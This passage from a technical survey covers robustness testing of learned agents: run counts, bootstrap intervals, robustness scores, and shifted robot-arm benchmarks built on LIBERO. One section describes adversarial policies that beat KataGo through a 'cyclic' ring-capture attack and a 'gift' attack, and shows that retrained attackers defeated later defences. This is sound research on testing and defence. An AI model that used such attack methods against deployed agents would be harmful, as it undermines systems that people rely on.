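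The number of runs needed also depends on the score. With paired seeds, Reveron-Fonseca needed 11 runs of each method to detect a 10-point difference in final success, but 93 to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that "acquired" the task. A run counts as having acquired the task if its agent crosses a threshold in two consecutive tests, and replaying the same saved agents changed this yes-or-no result for 8 of 30 runs.

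### Resampling runs and instances

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results already collected. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues introduced a version for experiments with several training runs and a limited test set in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data.

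For learned agents, the researcher first arranges the scores in a table with one row per training run and one column per instance. The procedure is then:

1. Draw R rows at random with replacement, so that some runs may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw L columns in the same way.
3. Average the scores where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

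To compare two methods tested on the same instances, the researcher resamples the same columns (test instances) for both, and the same rows (training runs) if the runs are paired. The researcher resamples only the columns for a claim about one fixed agent, and only the rows for a claim about a method on one fixed set of instances. Resampling individual episodes from the table would wrongly treat them as independent.

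The bootstrap can't reproduce an outcome that never occurred in the sample. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments with DQN on a small navigation task, about 5% of training runs ended very badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁰). Every resample would then contain none either, so the interval would be too narrow and its centre too high. On this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average.

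### The interquartile mean and the Atari study

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed how much small numbers of runs had distorted published comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with the equivalent of two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. They drew small groups from their 100 runs to see how much the results would have changed.

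Papers usually reported the median score across games. According to the study, this requires closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, SPR, the difference between the expected medians with 5 and 100 runs was more than a third of its average lead over a rival. Some other published gains came mostly from reporting the best score reached during training, the selection problem described earlier.

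Few laboratories had the compute for 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples runs within each game. They found these intervals worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three. Because the bootstrap keeps the games fixed, the intervals don't cover uncertainty about how an agent would perform on other games.

They also proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs and games. With ten runs on 26 games, that is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores. A few enormous scores can't dominate the interquartile mean, as they can an ordinary mean, and it varies less between sets of runs than the median does.

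In a robustness test, however, the dropped scores may be the important ones. If 16 of 20 runs score 90 and the other four score 0, the mean is 72 but the interquartile mean is 90. Patterson and colleagues saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They consider the interquartile mean most useful for averaging across many environments, where trivial and impossible games would otherwise distort the result. A tester who uses the interquartile mean to measure robustness should also report how many runs failed.

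Agarwal and colleagues then checked published claims of improvement on Procgen, using ten runs per game. They estimated the probability that a run of the newer method would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several of the claims this probability was only 50% to 70%, where 50% would mean no advantage, and for one it was 40% to 50%.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often use three to five runs when training is expensive. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of robust reinforcement learning, uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition in its main tests, and three seeds for its heavier robot simulations. If its tasks varied as much as the worked example, five runs on 20 shared instances would give a standard error of 8.6 points. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), which compares vision systems for robots, trained four of them with three seeds each. Their ranking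 was the same with every seed, although the best system's success rate ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%.

Researchers who use small or fast simulations can do more training runs. Pan's cellular-automaton benchmark used 20 training seeds, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 paired ones. In 2025, Bono and colleagues averaged results across 500 agents in their simplified Atari games.

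*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested the effect of extra runs by training with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear. The relative width of the confidence interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. The benchmark reports results from ten seeds, with intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

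### Why a shifted test may need more runs

Agents from different training runs can reach the same training score by relying on different cues, such as the colour or the shape of a goal. Their scores can then differ widely on a shifted test that separates those cues.

If the standard deviation between runs doubles from 8 to 16 points, the researcher needs four times as many runs to keep the run term the same. In the worked example, that means 20 runs instead of five.

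*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) measured this effect in image classifiers by training 50 copies of one network with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Measuring average accuracy with a standard error of at most 1 point would therefore take one run for ordinary images and six for pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

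The spread grew more under some shifts than others. The standard deviation was 0.3 points for brighter images and 0.2 points for photographs of objects in unusual settings.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek used reinforcement learning to train 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze with a black background. On a colour screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could detect the line through either colour channel. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line instead, about as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many others had no strong preference. If each agent were equally likely to prefer red or green, three training runs would all produce the same preference 25% of the time, and a researcher could mistake that preference for a property of the method.

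Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. In another experiment, with 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If that is the true rate, a study with 20 training runs has about a 4% chance of producing such an agent.

Policies can differ just as much on real robots. Cowling (2026) tested four copies of the SmolVLA policy, all trained on the same 200 demonstrations, in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* Their errors in predicting the actions in held-out recordings differed by only about 1%. On the robot, in dimmer light than during the demonstrations, the four copies started moving the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. The dimmer light may not be the main reason for this spread, because the recordings never include an arm that fails to start, so testing on them could not have revealed the weakness even in normal light.

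*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some training runs transferred to a real robot more reliably than others. In one task, some policies had learned to drop a peg above its hole and grasp it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing on the real robot.

A shift does not always increase the variation between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained language-model agents for machine-learning work with three seeds. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard deviation was 1.0 point on both familiar and shifted tasks. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, so this figure leaves out variation from earlier training. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true spread precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3.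 With ten runs, the range would be 0.7 to 1.8.

A researcher planning a shifted test should therefore run a pilot with more than three agents to estimate how much results vary between training runs under shifted conditions. The pilot can use the shift reserved for tuning, such as joint friction of 1.2 when the final test is at 1.4, so that the final test stays unseen. Results may vary more at 1.4, so the number of runs calculated from the pilot is better treated as a minimum.

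## Scoring robustness and wording the claim

The same test results can make either of two agents look more robust, depending on which score the tester reports. The tester should therefore choose a score that suits the decision it will inform, and limit the conclusion to what the test covered.

### Scores that rank agents differently

Suppose agent A succeeds in 95% of episodes under training conditions and 70% on a shifted test. Agent B falls from 60% to 50%, and an agent that acts at random stays at 5%. A reference policy reaches 80% on the shifted test.

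| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under training conditions | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Success on the shifted test | 70% | 50% | 5% |
| Generalisation gap | 25 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Share of performance retained | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Share of the reference policy's score | 88% | 63% | 6% |

The gap and the retained share both rank the random agent first and agent A last. But A succeeds most often on the shifted test, so it is the best of the three to use under those conditions.

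The retained share also needs a meaningful zero. If an agent's return falls from −100 to −150, dividing the new return by the old one gives 150%, as if the agent had improved. Wibowo and colleagues avoid this by placing every return on a scale from 0 to 1 between a fixed lower and upper bound. With bounds of −1,000 and 0, a return of −100 becomes 0.90, but it would be 0.50 with bounds of −200 and 0, so the tester has to state the bounds and use the same ones for every agent.

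The ranking of methods in published results can also depend on the score used. The RL-ViGen benchmark trained several methods to drive on highways in the CARLA simulator, then tested them with new weather, lighting and road layouts. The table gives returns for two of these methods, taken from Wibowo and colleagues, who estimated the training figures from published learning curves.

| Condition | SRM | DrQ |
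|---|---|---|
| Training | 92 | 38 |
| Weather and lighting, easy | 90 | 32 |
| Weather and lighting, medium | 63 | 22 |
| Weather and lighting, hard | 45 | 23 |
| New road layouts | 13 | 16 |

DrQ's largest relative loss is 58%, the lowest maximum among the seven methods compared, while SRM loses 86% on new road layouts. But SRM's return is at least about twice DrQ's in all three weather conditions, and DrQ's is higher only on the new layouts, by just 3 points. A developer whose cars stay on highways would choose SRM, despite its larger worst-case loss.

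A curve of performance against severity is more informative than a score at one level. When RL-ViGen moved the camera in its robot-hand tasks, PIE-G succeeded 71% of the time at the easy setting and SGQN 73%. Those scores alone would have hidden the gap reported earlier for the hard setting, where PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%. A flat curve alone doesn't show robustness, since another method, VRL3, scored 0% with new colours at both settings. Where possible, the horizontal axis should show a physical quantity, such as friction or degrees of camera rotation, because "easy" and "hard" mean different things in different environments.

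| Decision | Most useful score |
|---|---|
| Which agent to use in known conditions | Return on the shifted test |
| How much performance an agent loses when conditions change | Generalisation gap, shown with both returns |
| How losses compare across tasks with different units | Share retained, if zero is meaningful and the starting scores are similar |
| Which shifts leave the most room for improvement | Score relative to a reference policy |
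| Where to set an agent's operating limits | Curve over severity |
| Whether to use an agent where any failure is very costly | Worst case |

The lowest score in a suite tends to be too low, because picking the minimum favors conditions where the agent was unlucky. If ten shifts are equally hard and their measured success rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too low on average. Suites with more conditions tend to produce lower minimums, so worst-case scores from suites of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Rerunning the lowest-scoring condition on fresh instances removes the bias, as it does for a checkpoint chosen as the best of many.

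### How the choice of shifts moves the average

Suppose a suite has three hard shifts, on which an agent succeeds 20% of the time, and seven easy ones, on which it succeeds 90% of the time. The mean is

(3 × 20% + 7 × 90%) / 10 = 69%.

If the designer adds ten more easy shifts, the mean rises to

(3 × 20% + 17 × 90%) / 20 = 79.5%,

although the agent hasn't changed. The new shifts could be ten slightly different levels of brightness, which are easy to generate and add little information.

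The added shifts can also reverse a ranking. A second agent that succeeds on 60% of the hard shifts and 75% of the easy ones averages 70.5% on the original suite, ahead of the first agent's 69%. On the larger suite it averages 72.75% and trails the first agent by almost 7 points. Both rankings are valid, but they depend on how many easy shifts the designer included.

Testers should therefore report each shift separately. A reader can then see that the first agent fails on the hard shifts, which they couldn't tell from 69% or 79.5% alone. To give a single figure, the tester can weight each condition by how often it occurs in use, as the traffic-light study did with its intersections. If those frequencies are unavailable, the tester can average within each kind of change first and then across kinds, so that ten brightness levels don't count ten times as much as one change in friction. This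 is still a choice of weights, so the report should state it.

### Scoring a change that happens during use

Testing a runtime shift requires measuring performance over time, because an agent that fails briefly and recovers can have the same average score as one that gets steadily worse.

Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score for agents that keep learning after a change. The tester first puts performance on a scale from 0 to 1, then chooses a window before the change, a window after it, and a target that counts as recovery. The score is

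SAS = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)].

Here E is performance at the end of the second window, T the time taken to recover and H the length of that window. If the agent needs to recover but never reaches the target, T equals H. G is the rebound, meaning E minus the lowest performance after the change. F combines the average before the change, B, with the average after it, P:

F = P − [(1 − P) / (2 − P)] × (P − B).

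The numerator is high when the agent performs well both on average and at the end. The denominator lowers the score for slow recovery, but by less if the agent rebounds strongly or ends near 1.

In the gridworld experiments, two very different responses received almost the same score. The figures are averages over five runs, with a recovery target of 0.90.

| Measurement | DQN after the observation changed | PPO after the reward changed |
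|---|---|---|
| Average success before | 0.958 | 0.734 |
| Average success after | 0.440 | 0.679 |
| Lowest success after | 0.168 | 0.500 |
| Success at the end | 0.612 | 0.620 |
| Recovery time, out of 150 episodes | 127.6 | 90.0 |
| Shift adaptation score | 0.530 | 0.544 |

DQN's success rate collapsed and then partly recovered, while PPO's fell much less. An operator who can't tolerate a period of frequent failure would strongly prefer PPO's response, but their scores differ by only 0.014.

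The formula can even give a higher score to an agent that collapses further. Suppose two agents average 0.6 both before and after the change, end at 0.6 and never reach the recovery target. One drops as low as 0.1 and the other only to 0.5. The first agent's larger rebound reduces its penalty, so it scores 0.50 and the steadier agent scores 0.44. A higher average before the change also raises F, so if two agents have identical results afterward, the one that fell further scores higher.

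The shared recovery target is also a problem for PPO, which averaged about 0.73 before the change. If its success rate dips below that level, it has to reach 0.90 to count as recovered. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing the score along with the separate measurements, which are more informative. For a frozen agent, they recommend comparing its performance under changed and unchanged conditions instead.

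*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating an agent's returns as a time series. In its hypothetical example, three agents have the same average return of 10 while conditions gradually worsen. One agent's returns stay level, another's decline slowly, and the third's start highest but end lowest. The average alone would not show the third agent's decline.

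If the tester controls when the change happens, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running a treated group and an unchanged control group. They estimate the effect with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the treated group's change. For example, if the treated agents fall from 20 to 12 while the control agents fall from 20 to 19, the estimated effect is

(12 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −7.

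In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, the two groups behave identically until the change, so any later difference between them is due to the change. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for environments with random events.

If the tester can't control the timing, they recommend fitting a trend to the observed returns and forecasting the next 100 episodes with 99% prediction intervals. An agent counts as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap. The trend shows whether performance is declining, but the forecast is reliable only if future conditions resemble those already observed.

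Fujimoto and colleagues tried both approaches on A2C and PPO agents playing Atari games, using attacks that altered the screen image to mislead the agent. Under constant attack from the halfway point, PPO generally lost at least as much return as A2C. When attacks came at random moments, PPO's forecasts were higher, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. The researchers suggest that PPO recovers between attacks. But the two comparisons also use different scores, since the first measures loss and the second measures the level of performance. PPO started with higher returns in every game, so it had more to lose, like the better of agents A and B.

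The severity of a change can also be hard to reduce to one number. In a simulated power system run by five cooperating agents, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced some of the agents with ones trained in a different group. Replacing one or two had little effect, but replacing three caused a dramatic drop in performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent was worse still. A curve that showed only the number of replacements would not distinguish trained replacements from untrained ones.

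### Random disturbances and a search for failures

Most shifted tests draw conditions at random from a chosen range and estimate average performance, while an adversarial test searches for conditions in which the agent fails. Suppose an agent plays perfectly except in one opening out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 random openings has about a 90% chance of missing the weakness. An opponent who finds that opening can use it in every game, so the agent can lose every time despite averaging 99.99% on random openings.

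Training against random disturbances may offer little protection from an attacker that searches for the most damaging ones. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) when an attacker removed some of their available actions. A simple defence that randomly dropped actions reduced the loss under a targeted attack from 2.45 to 1.82. Another defence, based on a collection of random sets of missing actions, did not reduce the loss, which was 2.64.

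The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo played without search, it lost all 1,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of the games.

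The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to recognize the danger. Human experts have learned to use this "cyclic" attack themselves. KataGo's ordinary results didn't reveal the weakness, because opponents who play normally rarely create such positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of the training games from positions like those in the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against KataGo. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, built to find out whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

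Defended programs could beat attackers they had trained against. The original attacker won 0% of its games against KataGo with the first defence. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, its win rate rose to 92%. This further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence. New attackers also succeeded against the other defences.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
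|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
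| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. More search often helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But the defences still failed at visit counts well above those needed for superhuman play, which the December 2023 network reached at about 64 visits.

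A search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't prove the agent is robust, because the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only 4% of games to the separately trained attacker at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there might have called it robust, but the last attacker in the series won 42% of games at sixteen times as many visits.

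A test against an old attack is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers. In 720 games from 24 fixed openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker won 23.9%, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. This is good evidence that the new design handles those positions better. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and such an attacker could win far more than 23.9% of games.

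KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, which play more strongly for the same amount of search, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The earlier vision transformer's defeat shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't measure how often a newly trained attacker would beat the new networks. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's developer, lists circular groups among what Go programs still struggle with.

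Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on how the conditions arise. Wind varies regardless of a drone's weaknesses, so an operator may mainly need to know the drone's average success in realistic wind and how often it crashes. Someone attacking a security system can try many approaches and repeat the one that works, so a high average is little comfort. For that setting, the report should state how much computing power the search for successful attacks used, what access the attacker had to the agent and which attacks the search started from.

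### Wording the claim

Wibowo and colleagues recommend limiting robustness claims to the conditions tested. A claim should name the component that changed, its range of values in training and in testing, and whether it changed before or during the episode. It should also identify the agents, give the number of training runs and test instances, and include a margin of error. If the test used an adversarial search, the claim should also describe the attacker in detail.

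Leaving out one condition can change what readers conclude. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had beaten KataGo two games to one. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* does not mention that Shin received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that the handicap was worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, both less than the value of the handicap. The result supports a claim about handicap games under those time limits, but not about even games.

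The same care applies to a research result. Suppose a researcher runs the HalfCheetah test specified earlier, in which only joint friction leaves its training range, and writes:

> PPO agents are robust to changes in dynamics.

This covers every change in dynamics and every PPO agent, while the test covered one setting in one simulated robot. With invented results, a supported version would be:

> Ten PPO agents, trained with different seeds on HalfCheetah with joint friction from 0.5 to 1.1, walked 20 metres in 93% of test episodes within that range. With frozen weights and friction fixed before each episode, they succeeded in 88% of episodes at friction 1.2, 74% at 1.3 and 41% at 1.4. Each agent ran on the same 200 test instances at every level. At 1.4, the weakest agent succeeded in 12% of episodes and a reference policy succeeded in 95%.

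In an abstract, the researcher could shorten the claim to "Ten PPO agents trained on HalfCheetah with joint friction up to 1.1 still walked 20 metres in 74% of episodes at 1.3, but in only 41% at 1.4." The margins of error can go in the results table. The longer version leaves out the word "robust" because whether 74% is good enough depends on what the robot is for. It also doesn't cover friction that changes mid-stride, a heavier torso or a faulty sensor.

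## Robot manipulation policies: a worked case in simulation and on real robots

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built three shifted tests from one popular robot-arm benchmark, and others checked simulators against real arms. Most of the policies they tested are vision-language-action models, which are built from a large pretrained model. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output arm movements.

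### A benchmark that repeats its training tasks

LIBERO, published in 2023, is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on demonstrations of 40 of them, in four suites of ten, and then test it on the same 40. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction, the objects, the background and the rule for success stay the same between training and testing, while the objects' starting positions move by amounts too small to see. The test is therefore closer to rerunning the training mazes than to drawing new ones, and a policy that has memorised where to reach can score above 95%.

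Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all score above 90% on LIBERO, after changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. When the objects moved further or the task changed slightly, success rates fell to nearly zero, but π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite with moved objects, where the other two scored 0%. In a separate test, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4 units.

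Some of the researchers' demonstrations are diagnostic and can't be scored fairly. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing, a policy told to pick it up reached for where the bottle usually stood, and it did much the same when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". The first task is impossible, and the nonsense instruction has no right response. The moved-object test is fairer because the object is still visible and the instruction still applies.

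Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, separated the shifts by cause, with 10,030 test tasks covering seven factors. In the first round of tests, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 78.5% with new backgrounds. They then removed tasks that all or most of the baseline policies had solved, so an overall score on the finished benchmark doesn't measure the success rate under such shifts in general.

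Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions reduced performance relatively little because the policies often ignored them. On the Object suite, the OpenVLA-OFT policy did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup, policies usually fetched the original object. The scene had probably been enough to identify the task in training, so the policies didn't need to use the instructions. CoinRun agents likewise ignored the coin because they hadn't needed to use it in training.

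### Training on the shifts

Fei and colleagues also generated more than 20,000 demonstrations under shifted conditions and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them.

| Factor changed | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
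| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The camera result accounts for much of the overall gain. The test moves the camera by 15° to 75°. The training cameras never had exactly the same position as the test cameras, but their angles differed by only 5°, so after this training the camera test is close to in-distribution. The extra demonstrations did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success on the starting-pose test reached only 30%.

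Newer policies score higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the shifted LIBERO-Plus tasks and 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks for a policy fine-tuned on the official demonstrations. The best competitor in its comparison, π0.5, scored 85.7% on the shifted tasks.

### Forty-two shifts on eight tasks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the arm is moving. It has 22 static shifts (S01 to S22) and 20 runtime shifts (D01 to D20). In one runtime shift, the target moves as the gripper approaches. In another, the robot loses an object on the way and has to fetch it again. The designers randomly chose two tasks from each suite for evaluation and kept the other 32 for training, which gave 335 shifted test instances and 1,313 training instances.

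They tested 17 policies, seven of which are shown in the table. Some are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 30 episodes per task and shift.

| Policy | Unshifted | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
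| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, runtime shifts lower scores by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and static shifts lower them by about 32. The ranking of the policies also changes. FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points without a shift but trails it by 3.7 points under runtime shifts.

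These averages combine harmless changes with ones that cause almost complete failure. For π0.5, three of the 20 runtime shifts cause more than half of the total loss in performance: an object blocking the destination, an obstacle in the arm's path and a camera that moves. Rewording the instructions does not reduce its performance.

### The shift that almost nobody survives

Shift S20 changes the timing of control. LingBot-VA succeeds in 86.7% of episodes under it and X-VLA in 71.7%, while none of the other 15 policies exceeds 5%.

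*LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines S20 as a fixed delay or a change in the control rate, the replanning rate, or the number of actions executed before the policy receives a new observation. The definition gives no values and no reason for the two exceptions.

One possible cause is each policy's action format, which the designers did not standardize. Suppose a policy moves the gripper 10 cm by sending ten commands of "1 cm further". If the robot executes only every second command, the gripper stops at 5 cm. A policy that sends ten target positions instead can lose half of them and still bring the gripper close to 10 cm. The second policy would do better because of its command format, regardless of what it had learned about delays.

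Plan length could also matter. OpenVLA-OFT predicts 8 actions at a time, π0.5 10, and FastWAM 32, so a fixed window of 16 actions would fit within FastWAM's plan but exceed the other two. Plan length can't be the whole explanation, since FastWAM also fails, at 2.8%.

If all 17 policies received the same setting, the two successes show that the tasks remain possible, but not that the disturbance was equally strong for every policy. S20 is a reasonable test for a developer whose robot will have that delay. It isn't yet a fair comparison of what the other 15 policies learned, because a reader can't tell how far the setting is from each policy's normal timing. A curve over several delays would help, since most policies already score about as low as possible on S20.

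The S20 shift also determines which of the two policies ranks higher. Under static shifts, LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by 68.7% to 66.7%, but without S20, π0.5 would lead by 69.9% to 67.9%.

### A contestant that also checked the tasks

The designers reviewed every shifted instance in six rounds. In each round they ran π0.5 twice on each instance and watched the videos, 19,776 in all. They checked that the shift had happened, that the task still made sense and that the arm had a feasible route. They corrected unclear or invalid instances and removed those they could not fix.

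Few robustness tests are checked this thoroughly, and the checking catches mistakes that a program might miss, such as an obstacle that never appears. But judging from a video that a task is feasible doesn't prove that it is, so only the runs in which π0.5 succeeded are proof.

Using π0.5 for this job could also favour it in the comparison. If its odd behaviour prompted a reviewer to soften a shift or move an obstacle, the final instances would suit π0.5 better than they suit a policy the reviewer hadn't watched. π0.5 has the second-smallest average loss under runtime shifts, which is consistent with such a bias, but a good policy could get the same result without it. The designers could have used a policy outside the comparison or had people steer the arm through each test instance.

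The other policies' results supply some of the missing evidence that the shifted tasks are possible, since each policy can serve as a reference for the rest. For every shift in every suite where it applies, at least one policy succeeds in 40% or more of the episodes. When an object blocks the destination in the Object suite, 16 policies score 0% but LingBot-VA scores 100%, so those 16 failures reflect limits of the policies rather than an impossible task. A best score of 40% is weaker evidence, because each suite has only two test tasks and one of them could still be impossible.

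### What eight tasks can support

The tasks within a suite are also very similar. In both Object tasks the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, and in both Spatial tasks it puts a bowl on a plate. On the Goal suite with a blocked destination, eight of the 17 policies score exactly 50.0%, most likely because they always complete one task and never the other.

The comparison between π0.5 and FastWAM shows how much depends on the choice of tasks. These are their averages over the runtime shifts:

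| Suite | π0.5 | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| Object | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| Spatial | 83.7% | 68.2% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 59.0% | 72.3% |

π0.5 leads in three suites and trails by 13 points in the fourth. If the suites were four random samples of tabletop work, its overall lead of 3.7 points would have a standard error of about 6 points. The reversal is real for these eight tasks and unproven for others. A developer with long tasks in mind might well prefer FastWAM.

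Without any shift, OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% both here and in Fei and colleagues' tests, but π0 scores 63.8% here and 94.2% there. Either these eight tasks happen to be hard for π0, or it was run differently. Until someone finds out which, π0's low scores under the shifts are hard to interpret.

The benchmark measures how policies handle familiar tasks under new conditions. Its designers state that the published checkpoints may have encountered the evaluation tasks before, and scores of 97% without a shift suggest that many did.

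### Two benchmarks, two cameras

The evaluation also included OpenVLA-OFT+, which Fei and colleagues trained on shifted demonstrations, starting from OpenVLA-OFT_m. The extra training had given an advantage of 11.6 points on the other benchmark, but it doesn't help on this one. OpenVLA-OFT+ and OpenVLA-OFT_m score 59.2% and 59.3% under the new static shifts, and 63.8% and 64.3% under runtime shifts.

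The camera scores may explain why. The table includes OpenVLA-OFT_w, a version that uses only the fixed camera overlooking the scene, without a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Policy | Wrist camera | Camera shifts in LIBERO-Plus | Camera position shift (S15) in LIBERO-Pro2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | Yes | 55.6% | 13.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | Yes | 92.8% | 9.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | No | 10.4% | 65.0% |

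Fei and colleagues moved only the overview camera, so a policy with a wrist camera still had one unchanged view. S15 can displace either camera, and the policy without a wrist camera does far better than the two that have one. This is probably because S15 mainly disturbs the wrist view, and OpenVLA-OFT+ was never trained on that kind of disturbance. Both tests are labelled as changes in camera position, but they seem to measure different things.

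This is one policy on eight tasks, so it doesn't prove that training on shifts never generalizes. But if a policy improves on a benchmark's shifts after training on similar ones, the gain still needs to be confirmed on shifts that someone else designed.

### Combined shifts

The designers also tested five policies under two or three shifts at once and concluded that robustness to single shifts does not reliably carry over to combinations. Their most striking case pairs a changed opening for the object (S09) with a new object colour (S13). The result was very different when they paired an object blocking the destination (D03) with a displaced robot joint (D19).

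| Shift | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed opening | 69.6% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| New colour | 94.2% | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| Both | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Blocked destination | 17.6% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Displaced joint | 62.9% | 78.3% | 93.3% |
| Both | 60.0% | 73.8% | 80.8% |

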